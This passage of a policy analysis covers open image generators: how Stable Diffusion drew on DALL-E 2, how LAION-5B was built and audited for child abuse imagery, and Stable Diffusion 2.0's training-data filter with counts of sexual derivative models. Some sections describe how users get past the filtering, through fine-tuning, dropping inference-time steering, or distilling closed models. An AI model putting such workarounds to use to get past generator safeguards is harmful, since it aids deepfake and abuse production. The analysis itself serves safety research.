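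In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, Runway describes Stable Diffusion as a continuation of its own earlier research and thanks Stability AI for donating the computing power. Before Stable Diffusion's public release, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with it. DALL-E 2's users had made about 3 million in total by 18 May.

### Did Stable Diffusion copy DALL-E 2?

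Casper, Christoffersen and Yew call Stable Diffusion a "copycat" and write that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration. Stability AI makes a weaker claim in its launch announcement, which says the model builds on latent diffusion, combined with "insights" from DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, the work of its employee Katherine Crowson and many others. Whether Stable Diffusion counts as a copy depends on whether Stability AI took the method from DALL-E 2, the knowledge that such a model was possible, or the motive to build one.

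The two methods are quite different. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, divide the work of DALL-E 2 between two networks. CLIP, OpenAI's older network for matching pictures with text, can summarise any picture as a list of numbers z. Given a caption c, a network called the prior first invents a suitable summary. A second network, the decoder, then makes a picture x that fits the summary:

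P(x | c) = P(z | c) · P(x | z, c)

The left side is the probability of a picture given the caption. The prior gives the first factor on the right, and the decoder gives the second. The equation holds because CLIP always gives the same picture the same summary. The prior is also a diffusion model, but it removes noise from summaries instead of pictures. It generates two summaries and keeps the one that fits the caption better.

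The decoder is GLIDE's large network, adapted to take in the summary, and two more diffusion models enlarge its pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the caption guides the denoising network directly, without a prior, and the autoencoder produces the full-size picture in one pass, without enlarging networks.

Stable Diffusion probably lost little by leaving out the prior, the most distinctive part of DALL-E 2. Ramesh and colleagues compared a small version of their full design with a small decoder that received CLIP's summary of the caption directly. Judges preferred the full design 57% of the time for photorealism and 53% of the time for matching the caption, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The prior therefore helped but was far from essential, at least at that size.

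The version of DALL-E 2 in the paper was also no more photorealistic than GLIDE. It won 48.9% of the comparisons for photorealism, which is a tie given the margin of error, and lost on matching captions, with 45.3%. Its clear advantage was variety, where it won 70.5%. OpenAI trained the version that the public saw for longer and on more data, and kept its details private. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew list withholding the architecture among OpenAI's precautions, but OpenAI withheld it only for that version. Ramesh and colleagues published the architecture, training settings and dataset sizes for the research models.

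Ramesh and colleagues, in turn, used two techniques from the latent-diffusion paper to train DALL-E 2's enlarging networks. They also cite Crowson's earlier diffusion models, which used CLIP's caption summaries.

Stable Diffusion processes captions with a version of CLIP, an important component whose weights OpenAI had itself released. CompVis credits Google's Imagen paper, published in May 2022, with the idea of using a ready-made text network and leaving it unchanged. Stability AI's partners therefore did learn from the closed laboratories that spring, but the lesson they name came from Google rather than OpenAI.

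DALL-E 2 may have mattered more as proof that such a model was possible. Investors and engineers are more willing to back a large training run when they have seen one succeed elsewhere. In its risk document, which Vox quotes, OpenAI warned that showing the technology's potential "could motivate various actors to increase their investment". OpenAI felt competitive pressure too. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up.

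Even before DALL-E 2, Rombach and colleagues wanted to make image generation accessible to more researchers, and they had already published their model's weights. DALL-E 2 added demand for an open model, because many people had seen its pictures but were stuck on a waiting list. OpenAI's caution may have made an open rival more attractive.

Withholding the DALL-E 2 paper would therefore have delayed Stable Diffusion very little. The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had not shown the model at all, since Stability AI's donation may have depended on excitement about DALL-E 2. This is a guess, because neither of Stability AI's launch posts gives the date of its decision to pay for the training. Even without DALL-E 2, Google's announcement of Imagen seven weeks later would have provided similar proof of what such models could do.

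### Rebuilding DALL-E 2's own design

Others did try to follow OpenAI's recipe. Phil Wang, an independent programmer, began an open version of the code in April 2022, and LAION's volunteers used it to train a prior and a decoder over the following months. They produced working parts but no real rival to DALL-E 2. Kakao Brain, a research company owned by the South Korean internet firm Kakao, got further. In December 2022 it released Karlo, a complete model with a prior, a decoder and networks to enlarge the images, trained on about 115 million captioned pictures.

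By the "same method" standard, the gap was about eight months, nearly twice as long as the 138 days. That probably overstates how hard the method was to copy. By December a good open-weight model had been available for more than three months, and few people had a pressing reason to build another by a different method. Still, people had an unrestricted model before the faithful copy appeared, because rivals could use any method that worked, not just OpenAI's.

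### Are originators responsible for the copies?

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue that a developer should be responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of a model, including those that follow when others copy it. OpenAI had guarded its own service well, but it had also shown that such a model was possible and described much of the method. Others had already copied its language model GPT-3. They conclude that OpenAI shares responsibility for the harm with Stability AI and with Hugging Face, which hosted the weights.

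They also complain that OpenAI's risk document barely mentions copying. But the passage Vox quotes shows that OpenAI had at least named the mechanism, which makes the document a little better than they suggest and also makes it harder for OpenAI to call the copies unforeseeable.

Their practical reason for concentrating on originators is that a regulator would have few companies to watch, because building the first model of its kind takes more money and talent than building the next. OpenAI's terms of use, by contrast, could not bind Stability AI, which never had to accept them. The regulator they suggest is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which made Google set up a privacy programme with regular audits after its social network Buzz exposed users' contacts in 2010. They concede that the FTC usually acts after the harm is done. It could also call Google's conduct deceptive only because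 Google had made promises about privacy, and image-generator companies promise very little about how their models will behave.

They want developers to limit what a model can do and who can use it, and to publish a full account of its costs and benefits. They estimate that the costs of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion outweigh the benefits, because the main benefit is entertainment and the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes can be devastating.

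Several commenters disputed that estimate. One asked whether someone in the 1910s should have rejected film because it could spread propaganda. Another pointed out that society permits cameras even though people use them for voyeurism, and suggested that image generators could improve teaching materials. One of the three replied that film had obvious uses beyond entertainment and doubted that image generators would ever be as valuable. Another of the three welcomed the educational use but thought a model trained on a narrower set of pictures would be enough. The commenters have the better case, because nobody could list the benefits of a technology a few months old, and a rule requiring such a list would block many harmless inventions.

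A commenter objected that the post gave no numbers for the harm and asked whether it concerned 100 victims a year. The reply cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. Those deepfakes show a serious problem, but they predate these models, so the figure doesn't measure the harm the models added. Another commenter had used Stable Diffusion for a week and found that realistic fakes of people took a lot of time and were probably easier to make in Photoshop. One of the three answered that the danger came from newer tools for editing photographs and for adapting the model to a particular person. That was mostly a forecast in 2022, but it turned out to be correct, judging by the later spread of abuse to private individuals that Kamachee and colleagues describe.

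The dispute over inevitability matters most for policy. A commenter argued that if OpenAI had held back, someone else would have built the model, and that stopping this would require an unjustified intrusion on the open internet. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew accept that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and they value any delay that gives regulators and safety researchers time. They say they do not want government bans. The history of latent diffusion supports the commenter as far as the method is concerned. But delay can be worthwhile even when the outcome is certain, and OpenAI's announcement may have shortened that delay.

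Another commenter preferred to regulate use, as societies do with gene editing, and to make both creating and sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. One of the three found this compatible with their view, but thought regulators first needed better technical means of preventing misuse, and that developers should delay more powerful models until those existed.

In this case the argument fits Stability AI better than OpenAI. Stability AI could have paid for filtered training data or waited, and it released the weights knowing what data the model had been trained on. But others shared in the decision, and shared projects make it easy to disown the result. Runway and LMU Munich employed the lead developers, Stability AI paid for the computing, and Hugging Face hosted the file. One commitment in *Stable Safety*, Stability AI's current safety policy, covers only "versions of Stable Diffusion developed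 exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes the version released on 22 August 2022.

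## LAION-5B and its replacements: where the training images come from

Stable Diffusion's developers had a published method and donated computing power. They also needed hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, because an image generator learns what a word looks like from pictures that come with that word. OpenAI had collected such pictures for DALL-E but kept them to itself. The public collections were too small or had too few useful captions. MS-COCO had good captions, written by people, but only 330,000 pictures. YFCC100M had about 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, but OpenAI found useful text with only 15 million of them.

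*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection of 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and text, 2.32 billion of them in English.

### How LAION collected the pairs

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008. Many pages include alt text, a short description of a picture for people who can't see it. LAION's software extracted each picture's address and alt text, then downloaded the picture to examine it. About 300 small rented cloud computers did the downloading, and each got through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take four to six months without a supercomputer.

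Much alt text has little to do with the picture, so LAION scored every pair with OpenAI's CLIP, which turns the picture into a list of numbers v and the text into a list w. The score is their cosine similarity:

score = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The top part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part divides by the lengths of the lists, so that the score always lies between −1 and 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), which both have length 1, the score is 0.6. If w is (0.8, −0.6) instead, the score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. LAION threw out English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the 50 billion it started with. OpenAI had kept its training images private but released CLIP, which was enough for outsiders to filter pairs from the web themselves.

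LAION tried to filter out illegal pictures, but it kept legal, potentially offensive ones and tagged them. Each entry has scores for sexual content and watermarks, and users decide what to leave out. The sexual-content detector flagged about 3% of the pictures. LAION also used a simple scorer built on CLIP to select 120 million attractive pictures, and Stable Diffusion's later training drew on that selection. The published files contain web addresses, texts and scores, but no pictures.

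Schuhmann and colleagues tested LAION-5B by using it to retrain CLIP. OpenAI's largest version of CLIP, trained on private data, recognised 75.6% of the pictures in a standard test. The same design reached 72.8% with 400 million of LAION's pairs and 75.2% with the whole English part, so by this measure the public data was about as good as OpenAI's. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only, but Stability AI, one of its sponsors, paid to train a model on it and released that model for commercial use.

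### From a list of links to a training set

Someone who downloads LAION's list still has to fetch the pictures, and some of the links no longer work. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a loss of about 10%. A Stanford audit later that year found that about 30% of the links it checked had stopped working, but it concentrated on entries likely to be explicit, which websites probably delete more often. Websites also block automated downloads, a problem that *Theia* (2026) describes for another collection of links. Anyone who downloaded the pictures in 2022 therefore has an advantage over someone starting now.

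A link can also lead to a different picture from the one LAION saw, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that an attacker could use this to slip in harmful training examples. In early 2023, LAION computed a fingerprint of every picture so that users can detect a swap.

After downloading the images, developers clean the dataset. Nearly 30% of LAION-5B's English part consists of duplicates, according to a count cited in *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). The most detailed public account of the cleaning is *MONET*, from the company Jasper (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026). *MONET* started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, mostly from LAION and a similar collection named COYO, and kept 103.8 million.

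| Step in making MONET | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Raw pairs from open collections | 2.9 billion |
| Drop small or unattractive pictures, merge the sources, remove obvious duplicates, add generated pictures | 121.1 million |
| Remove sexual and other unsafe pictures | 118.6 million |
| Remove remaining duplicates, including cropped or mirrored copies | 111.5 million |
| Remove watermarked pictures, stock photographs and remaining small pictures | 103.8 million |

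The first round of filtering accounted for most of the removals. For safety, the team ran three detectors and removed any picture that at least one of them flagged, accepting that this would also remove some harmless pictures. To test whether the filtering helped, they trained two identical networks, one on MONET and one on 103.8 million random pairs from the raw pool. The network trained on MONET did better on all three automatic tests.

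The whole job took several months and about 175,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that would cost about $350,000. Generating new captions took 79% of the computing.

### Rewriting the captions

The idea of replacing alt text on a large scale caught on after OpenAI described its method alongside DALL-E 3 in 2023. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, includes a photograph of a white bathtub whose alt text was "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even accurate alt text tends to leave out the background, the number of objects and their positions.

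OpenAI therefore trained a captioner, a language model that also receives CLIP's summary F(i) of a picture i. Training adjusts it to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_j log P(t_j | t_1, …, t_{j−1}, F(i))

Here t_j is the j-th token of the caption, so the captioner learns to predict each token from the earlier ones and the picture. The team then fine-tuned it on a small set of long descriptions that covered surroundings, colours, style and any visible writing, and ran it over every picture in the training set.

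To measure the benefit, OpenAI trained three otherwise identical image generators: one on the original captions, one on 95% short generated captions and one on 95% long ones. Each model processed about a billion pictures, counting repeats. Both models trained with generated captions followed the original captions slightly better than the first model did, and long descriptions much better. CLIP scored the results, and the captioner also uses CLIP to process pictures, so the scores may slightly overstate the benefit. In another test, 95% generated captions worked better than 80% or 90%. OpenAI kept 5% original captions in the mix so that the model would not pick up the captioner's habits, such as always starting with "a".

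The method has one drawback, which is that a model trained only on long captions handles short prompts badly. OpenAI addressed this by having GPT-4 expand the user's prompt first. Zeng and colleagues later measured the effect with models trained on a smaller collection. On a test with short prompts, a model trained entirely on long captions scored 0.17 with the original prompts and 0.73 after a language model rewrote them.

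DALL-E 3 got 70.4% of the short prompts right in a test judged by GPT-4, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn that many improvements besides the new captions contributed. Their paper doesn't describe those improvements or the training details, and OpenAI described the training pictures only as coming from "publicly available and licensed sources". OpenAI kept most of DALL-E 3's recipe secret but published the idea of training on machine-written captions, which any rival with a captioner could use.

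*ShareGPT4V* (November 2023) described an open captioner that rivals could use, trained on 100,000 descriptions written by GPT-4's vision model. Human judges preferred GPT-4's captions 38.2% of the time and the open captioner's 35.3%, and called the rest comparable. Most image generators since then have trained on generated captions, according to Zeng and colleagues, who also found that the choice of captioner makes a substantial difference. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes recaptioning pictures in both Chinese and English.

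MONET's captions took roughly 138,000 processor-hours, while *GPIC* captioned a collection of similar size in about 1,500. MONET used four captioners, some of them slow, because a model trained on one captioner's style works less well with other styles, but most of that processing time was avoidable.

### What the audits found

Because LAION published its lists, outsiders could inspect them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M, the forerunner of LAION-5B, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. IT World Canada reported that Google's Imagen team, which trained on LAION-400M, found similar material in its own audit and judged the collection unfit for public use.

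In a 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues compared 3.2 million texts from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B to test whether the larger collection was worse. They used a program to estimate the probability that each text was hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. The share of texts above the cut-off was small in both collections, with hateful text at no more than about 0.7%, but it was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. One possible cause is that LAION had lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. They also found that removing sexual pictures left some of the hateful text behind. Recaptioning removes such text but keeps the pictures.

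The most serious finding came in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported on an audit of LAION-5B by the Stanford Internet Observatory. Looking at suspected CSAM is illegal for most people, so the team sent links, without opening the pictures, to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images and can recognise slightly altered copies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. Other fingerprint lists and an automatic classifier produced further candidates.

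The team checked more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected instances, and 404 Media reported that outside experts had confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this a significant undercount, because many links were dead and no list of known abuse images is complete. He guessed in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), that the true number was two to five times what his team had found.

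LAION disputes the higher estimates. It compared its stored fingerprints with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations and found 2,236 matching links, which LAION (2024) calls an upper bound. LAION had made its fingerprints in early 2023, so it could match many pictures whose links had since stopped working, which answers part of Thiel's objection. But the figure is an upper bound only for pictures those organisations already knew about. The fingerprints were also exact, so they would not match a resized copy. The true number could be several thousand, which is still less than one in a million of the entries.

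### What withdrawal achieved

LAION (2023) withdrew its collections on 19 December, the day before the report's official publication. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, without the advance warning customary in computer security. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links before the news drew attention to them.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, 255 days after the withdrawal. LAION removed the 2,236 links, then used its sexual-content scores and a list of keywords to remove about 65 million more entries. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries and most of the pornography. Both versions require users to state their affiliation. LAION also removed links to private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch (2024) had found in the collection.

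Publishing a cleaned list would let anyone compare it with the old one and see which links had been removed. Thiel feared this would give people a guide to abuse images, so LAION also deleted tens of millions of harmless links to hide which ones were dangerous. Laboratories with old copies can now clean them by deleting every link missing from the new list.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the pictures, so nobody can recall them. LAION could stop new downloads of the dataset from its own pages and ask others to delete their copies, but it could not make them do so or check whether they had.

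Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models that already existed. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that thousands of them probably derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked the company why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a planned retirement of old code. The removal did not affect altered versions that other people had made.

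Deleting 2,236 links would not have made a new model safe, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. Thiel blamed early Stable Diffusion's ability to produce CSAM partly on training data that mixed adult sexual material with ordinary pictures of children, so he wanted future collections to leave out one or the other. Re-LAION's stricter version goes some way towards that, and its 176 million deletions probably affect what a model can do more than the 2,236 do. The reason to remove the 2,236 is that a victim's abuse should not circulate as training material.

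The most useful lasting result may be a change in how people build image collections. Thiel said that LAION could have caught every known abuse image during the original crawl by working with a child-protection organisation, and LAION now recommends such checks to everyone. MONET's team compared its LAION pictures with the stricter Re-LAION list and dropped 1.29 million. Thiel suspects that closed developers may have had the same problem, but outsiders cannot inspect their data. If bad publicity leads more developers to hide their training data, outsiders will not be able to find future cases either.

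### Open collections after LAION

LAION's pictures are still in use. They account for 46.3 million of the 103.8 million pictures in MONET, and *TDDN* (2026) trained on about half a million from an older LAION selection. But newcomers no longer have to start with raw links. MONET includes captions and pictures already compressed into latents, so a team that uses the same autoencoder can skip the downloading, cleaning, captioning and compression. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids dead links by storing the pictures themselves.

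Aubin and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on MONET alone. It scored 0.74 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. DALL-E 3 scored 0.67, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.43, and Qwen-Image, the leading open-weight model in the comparison, scored 0.87. GenEval does not measure how realistic the pictures look, but the scores show that public data can support a model well beyond those of 2022.

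### Learning from other models' pictures

About 13% of MONET consists of pictures generated with open-weight models for use as training data. This is an easy way to get clean examples, because the prompt already serves as a caption. *Vision as a Dialect* (2025) generated 23 million pictures this way and considered it more efficient than cleaning up web data.

Training on too many generated pictures makes a model worse. Aubin and colleagues trained six small models on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and scored their output by FID (lower is better). The score was 8.1 with no generated pictures, 7.2 with 75% and 15.0 with 100%. The model trained only on generated pictures also produced less varied output. Keeping a quarter of the training set as real photographs was enough to prevent most of the damage.

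The pictures can also come from a closed model. For *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 91,000 examples from the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half were pictures made from written prompts, and the rest were edits, each with a picture, an instruction and GPT-4o's altered version. The researchers generated the prompts and instructions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, for six hours on one machine with eight processors.

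Janus-Pro's GenEval score rose from 0.76 to 0.80. It also gained the ability to edit pictures, scoring 3.26 on an editing test. The best open rival that Chen and colleagues listed scored 3.17 with at least ten times as many examples. The human evidence is limited, since a single judge made all 52 comparisons, preferring the new model's pictures in 52% of them and the old model's in 21%. Chen and colleagues refer to "GPT-4o-level" generation, but their tables do not include GPT-4o, so the tests show only that Janus-Pro improved.

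OpenAI had not disclosed even the architecture of GPT-4o's image generator, but Chen and colleagues did not need it. Training only requires examples of the desired result, and a closed service supplies those to every user. Keeping the recipe secret cannot prevent this kind of copying, because a follower can train a completely different network on the examples. A developer could limit how many pictures each customer may request, but 91,000 is a small number for a popular service, and several accounts could split the requests. Captions written by a closed model can transfer its skill in the same way, and one of MONET's four captioners was Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

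A closed model's safeguards carry over only partly to a model trained on its outputs. The closed service blocks prohibited pictures, so a collection of its outputs should contain very few of them, and a new model trained on nothing else would have little chance to learn them. This resembles data filtering and has the same weakness to later fine-tuning. But the checks that refuse a prompt or block a finished picture are separate programs, and training a new model on harmless pictures doesn't teach it to refuse. Janus-Pro also kept whatever it had learned from its earlier training data. Chen and colleagues tested image quality and how well their model followed instructions, but not safety, so how it handles prohibited requests is unknown.

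### Who still lacks data in 2026

A university group can now get enough training data for free. Zeng and colleagues, at Princeton, built i1 entirely from public collections, including pictures made with Midjourney and OpenAI's image generator. Such a group may lack the computing power to recaption all the images with a strong model, but MONET removes most of that need.

A competitor that wants only a decent image generator faces a modest expense. MONET took months to prepare, but a company can download the result and add licensed photographs, paid labelling and its own generated pictures. Data can still separate the best models from the rest, particularly in rendering text. Zeng and colleagues found that their smaller test models learned to write legibly only from collections full of writing.

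An individual can download the same collections, but would have more trouble getting the computing power needed to train a large model on them. Few people with bad intentions would train one anyway, because they can fine-tune an existing open-weight model on a small set of their own pictures, which curators of public collections cannot inspect or withdraw.

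## Stable Diffusion 2.0: removing sexual images from the training data

LAION had scored every picture in its collection for sexual content and let users decide how to use the scores. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion kept the sexual pictures. In November 2022, three months after releasing that model, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0. For this model, it had used the scores to remove sexual pictures before training.

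### How strict the filter was

LAION's detector gives each picture a punsafe score, which estimates the probability that the picture is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A picture rated 80% likely to be harmless scored 0.2, so it was excluded from the training set.

Such a cut-off can remove little of a collection. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that over 90% of the pictures in a smaller LAION selection scored below 0.2. But the filter removes a larger share of the pictures of people, because a nudity detector mistakes swimmers for nudes much more often than it does landscapes. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The model got better at drawing architecture and wildlife but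 worse at drawing people. OpenAI had already had a similar problem with DALL-E 2 and gave some of the remaining pictures more weight to correct it. Stability AI's account of its training mentions no such correction.

The company trained the new network from scratch, for 1.4 million steps of 2,048 pictures each, or about 2.9 billion pictures counting repeats. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, thought, as OpenAI did, that it was easier to add something to a trained model than to remove it. He said the filter was meant to protect children: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", is shorthand for sexual material.) Thiel also recommended keeping the two separate a year later, after his audit of LAION-5B.

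### A new text encoder

For version 2, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the new encoder greatly improved the pictures.

Many users disagreed, since their favourite prompts had stopped working. In *29th November 2022*, Willison (2022) gave the example of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name people had added to prompts to get better pictures. Fortune (2022) reported that celebrities had also become harder to depict. Some users suspected that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work. Mostaque denied this, saying that OpenAI's private data had contained many celebrities and artists, while LAION's data did not contain many. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called the encoder the most relevant change.

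The change of encoder may have protected some famous people by accident, because a model that can barely link an actress's name to her appearance is less useful for faking pictures of her. It didn't protect private people, whose names neither encoder would have linked to their appearance.

The filter drew accusations of censorship, and one group of users planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Mostaque answered that people could fine-tune the model to produce sexual content again. This was true, but it also meant that users could undo the safeguard.

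### The loosened filter in version 2.1

Stability AI relented within weeks and loosened the filter. On 7 December 2022 it released version 2.1, made by training version 2.0 further with a cut-off of 0.98 instead of 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The filter now excluded only pictures that the detector scored as almost certainly explicit. Stability AI said that it still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, whereas *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) calls the new threshold "much more lenient". How much explicit material got through depends on the scores the detector usually gives such material. If it gives nearly all pornography a score of 0.99, even the looser setting catches most of it.

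The extra training took 220,000 steps, so about 86% of version 2.1's training still used the strict filter.

Both versions could still produce nudity, as *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found for 2.0. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested a method that steers the model away from unsafe content while it makes a picture. This method prevented more inappropriate pictures in the unfiltered version 1.4 than filtering alone did in version 2.0, and combining the two worked best. However, a user of an open-weight model can leave the steering out.

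In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, and made ten pictures per prompt with each version. An automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5 and 14.4% from version 2.1. The improvement was clearest for openly sexual prompts. Prompts naming artists known for nudes could still produce nude figures in version 2.1, even when the prompt asked for clothes.

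### Counting the altered models

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, published by Kamachee and colleagues in December 2025 and later revised, calls Stable Diffusion 2.0 a success story for data filtering. The evidence comes from a large website where people share altered image models. The site marks sexual content and lets visitors filter by the original model. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual models derived from version 1.x, 186 from version 2.x and 19,015 from SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023.

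They also searched the site's pictures for three common words for sexual content. The searches returned at least 179,345 results for version 1.x and 128 for version 2.x, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. The true ratio is higher, because the site displays at most 100,000 results per search and one of the searches for version 1.x exceeded that.

These upload counts are weak evidence of how many people used each model or who was harmed. Much of the material probably shows invented adults or cartoon characters. The site had banned models of real people in May 2025, so the counts probably miss many of the models most relevant to NCII.

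### How much of the difference the filter explains

If people had simply ignored version 2.x, they would have made few harmless models from it as well as few sexual ones. Kamachee and colleagues report 0.49 sexual models for each harmless one for version 1.x and 0.20 for version 2.x. To check whether people ignored version 2.x, we can divide the number of sexual models by these ratios to estimate the number of harmless ones.

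| Altered models on the site | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Harmless (calculated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 81 |
| Sexual models per harmless one | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5 |

Version 1.x therefore had about 81 times as many harmless derivatives as version 2.x. The 199-fold difference in sexual models is the product of this 81-fold difference in general popularity and a 2.5-fold difference in the ratio of sexual to harmless derivatives. About a third of the models derived from version 1.x were sexual, compared with about a sixth of those from version 2.x, which is a real difference but far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

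The filter may also have caused some of the model's unpopularity, since it made the model worse at drawing people, which many users want to do. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that others had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content. But another user in their sample listed celebrities, artists and sexual content as weaknesses, and the filter accounts for only the last of these. Other developers also will not want to copy a safeguard that works by making a model unattractive to everybody.

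The effects of the changed encoder are hard to separate from those of the filter because both were introduced on the same day. The encoder could account for part of the improvement Wu and colleagues measured. Many of their prompts relied on artists' names, and a model whose encoder recognizes fewer artists may produce fewer nudes from such prompts.

Version 2.1, which loosened the filter, partly tests whether the strict filter was the main thing keeping people away. If it was, many of them should have come back. But the count of 186 covers versions 2.0 and 2.1 together, so few people made sexual models from either. This suggests that the main reason was the encoder or habit, although version 2.1 was still trained mostly on strictly filtered pictures.

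Habit alone could explain much of why people stayed with the 1.x series. Version 1.5 had come out on 20 October, about a month before version 2.0, and people had already built tools and altered models around the series. Add-ons made for the old encoder did not work with the new one, so even an unfiltered version 2.0 would have had to be good enough to make people start again.

SDXL fits the filtering explanation least well. Its denoising network had 2.6 billion weights, against about 860 million in the earlier versions, and its pictures were visibly better. It attracted about 100 times as many sexual derivatives as version 2.x, even though Stability AI's Joe Penna said in an interview with TechCrunch, reproduced by Techsores (2023), that the company had filtered the training data for "unsafe" imagery. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, SDXL was also the least explicit of the three versions,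 with 11.3% of its pictures flagged.

SDXL, the model that produced the least sexual content as released, became the basis for thousands of sexual models. Stability AI did not disclose SDXL's training data, and a loose filter might have left the model able to generate enough nudity for others to build on. But people evidently choose a model to alter for its general quality, and will work to add what it lacks.

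The filter probably reduced sexual use of version 2.x somewhat, but the counts are not enough to tell by how much. Measuring the effect requires comparing two models trained identically except for the filter, which researchers have since done.

### Whether one developer's restraint is worthwhile

Someone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1.5. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that restricting the next model protects nobody while an unrestricted one is available.

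Part of their answer is that small obstacles stop many people. They cite one researcher's conclusion that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the files. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even modest obstacles might deter them.

The comparison with piracy fits websites better than developers. A website that takes down a link makes an existing file harder to find, but a developer who releases a filtered model leaves the old file where it was. Filtering also works only if the person it is meant to deter has to alter the model themselves. A pupil who would need to do this at home may well give up, but one who uses a ready-made app doesn't have to, because the app's operator does it once for every customer.

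Kamachee and colleagues also argue that unrestricted tools become outdated. If the better models that follow all have safeguards, abusers must either accept worse pictures or put in more work. Defenders also have less work to do while abusers stay with an old model, because detectors may need further training to recognise pictures from newer ones. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a detector trained on pictures from version 1.5 recognised 98.4% of that model's pictures as fake, but only 36.7% of SDXL's pictures from the same prompts. Further training on pictures from the newer versions brought the detectors back to at least 96.6%.

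The ageing of a model limits abuse only if the model is not already good enough for that abuse. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the child-protection organisation Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to produce synthetic CSAM in dark-web communities of offenders, two years after version 1.5 was released. Newer models with safeguards had not made it obsolete for that purpose. The argument that ageing helps is stronger for convincing video, which the image generators of 2022 could not produce.

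It also depends on rivals showing the same restraint. If another developer releases an equally good model without safeguards nine months later, the first developer has only delayed unrestricted access by nine months. That delay may still be worth having, particularly if schools and police use the time.

Restraint therefore matters most in the first open model to reach a new level of ability, but Stability AI waited until its second model to remove sexual images from the training data. If the company had removed them for the August release, people who wanted an unrestricted model of that quality would have had to add the missing content themselves or wait for a rival to release one. By November they already had the August model, and nobody could withdraw the copies. "That model is in the hands of many people on their local machines," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection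 told reporters a year later, according to Fortune (2023).

### The cost of being first to filter

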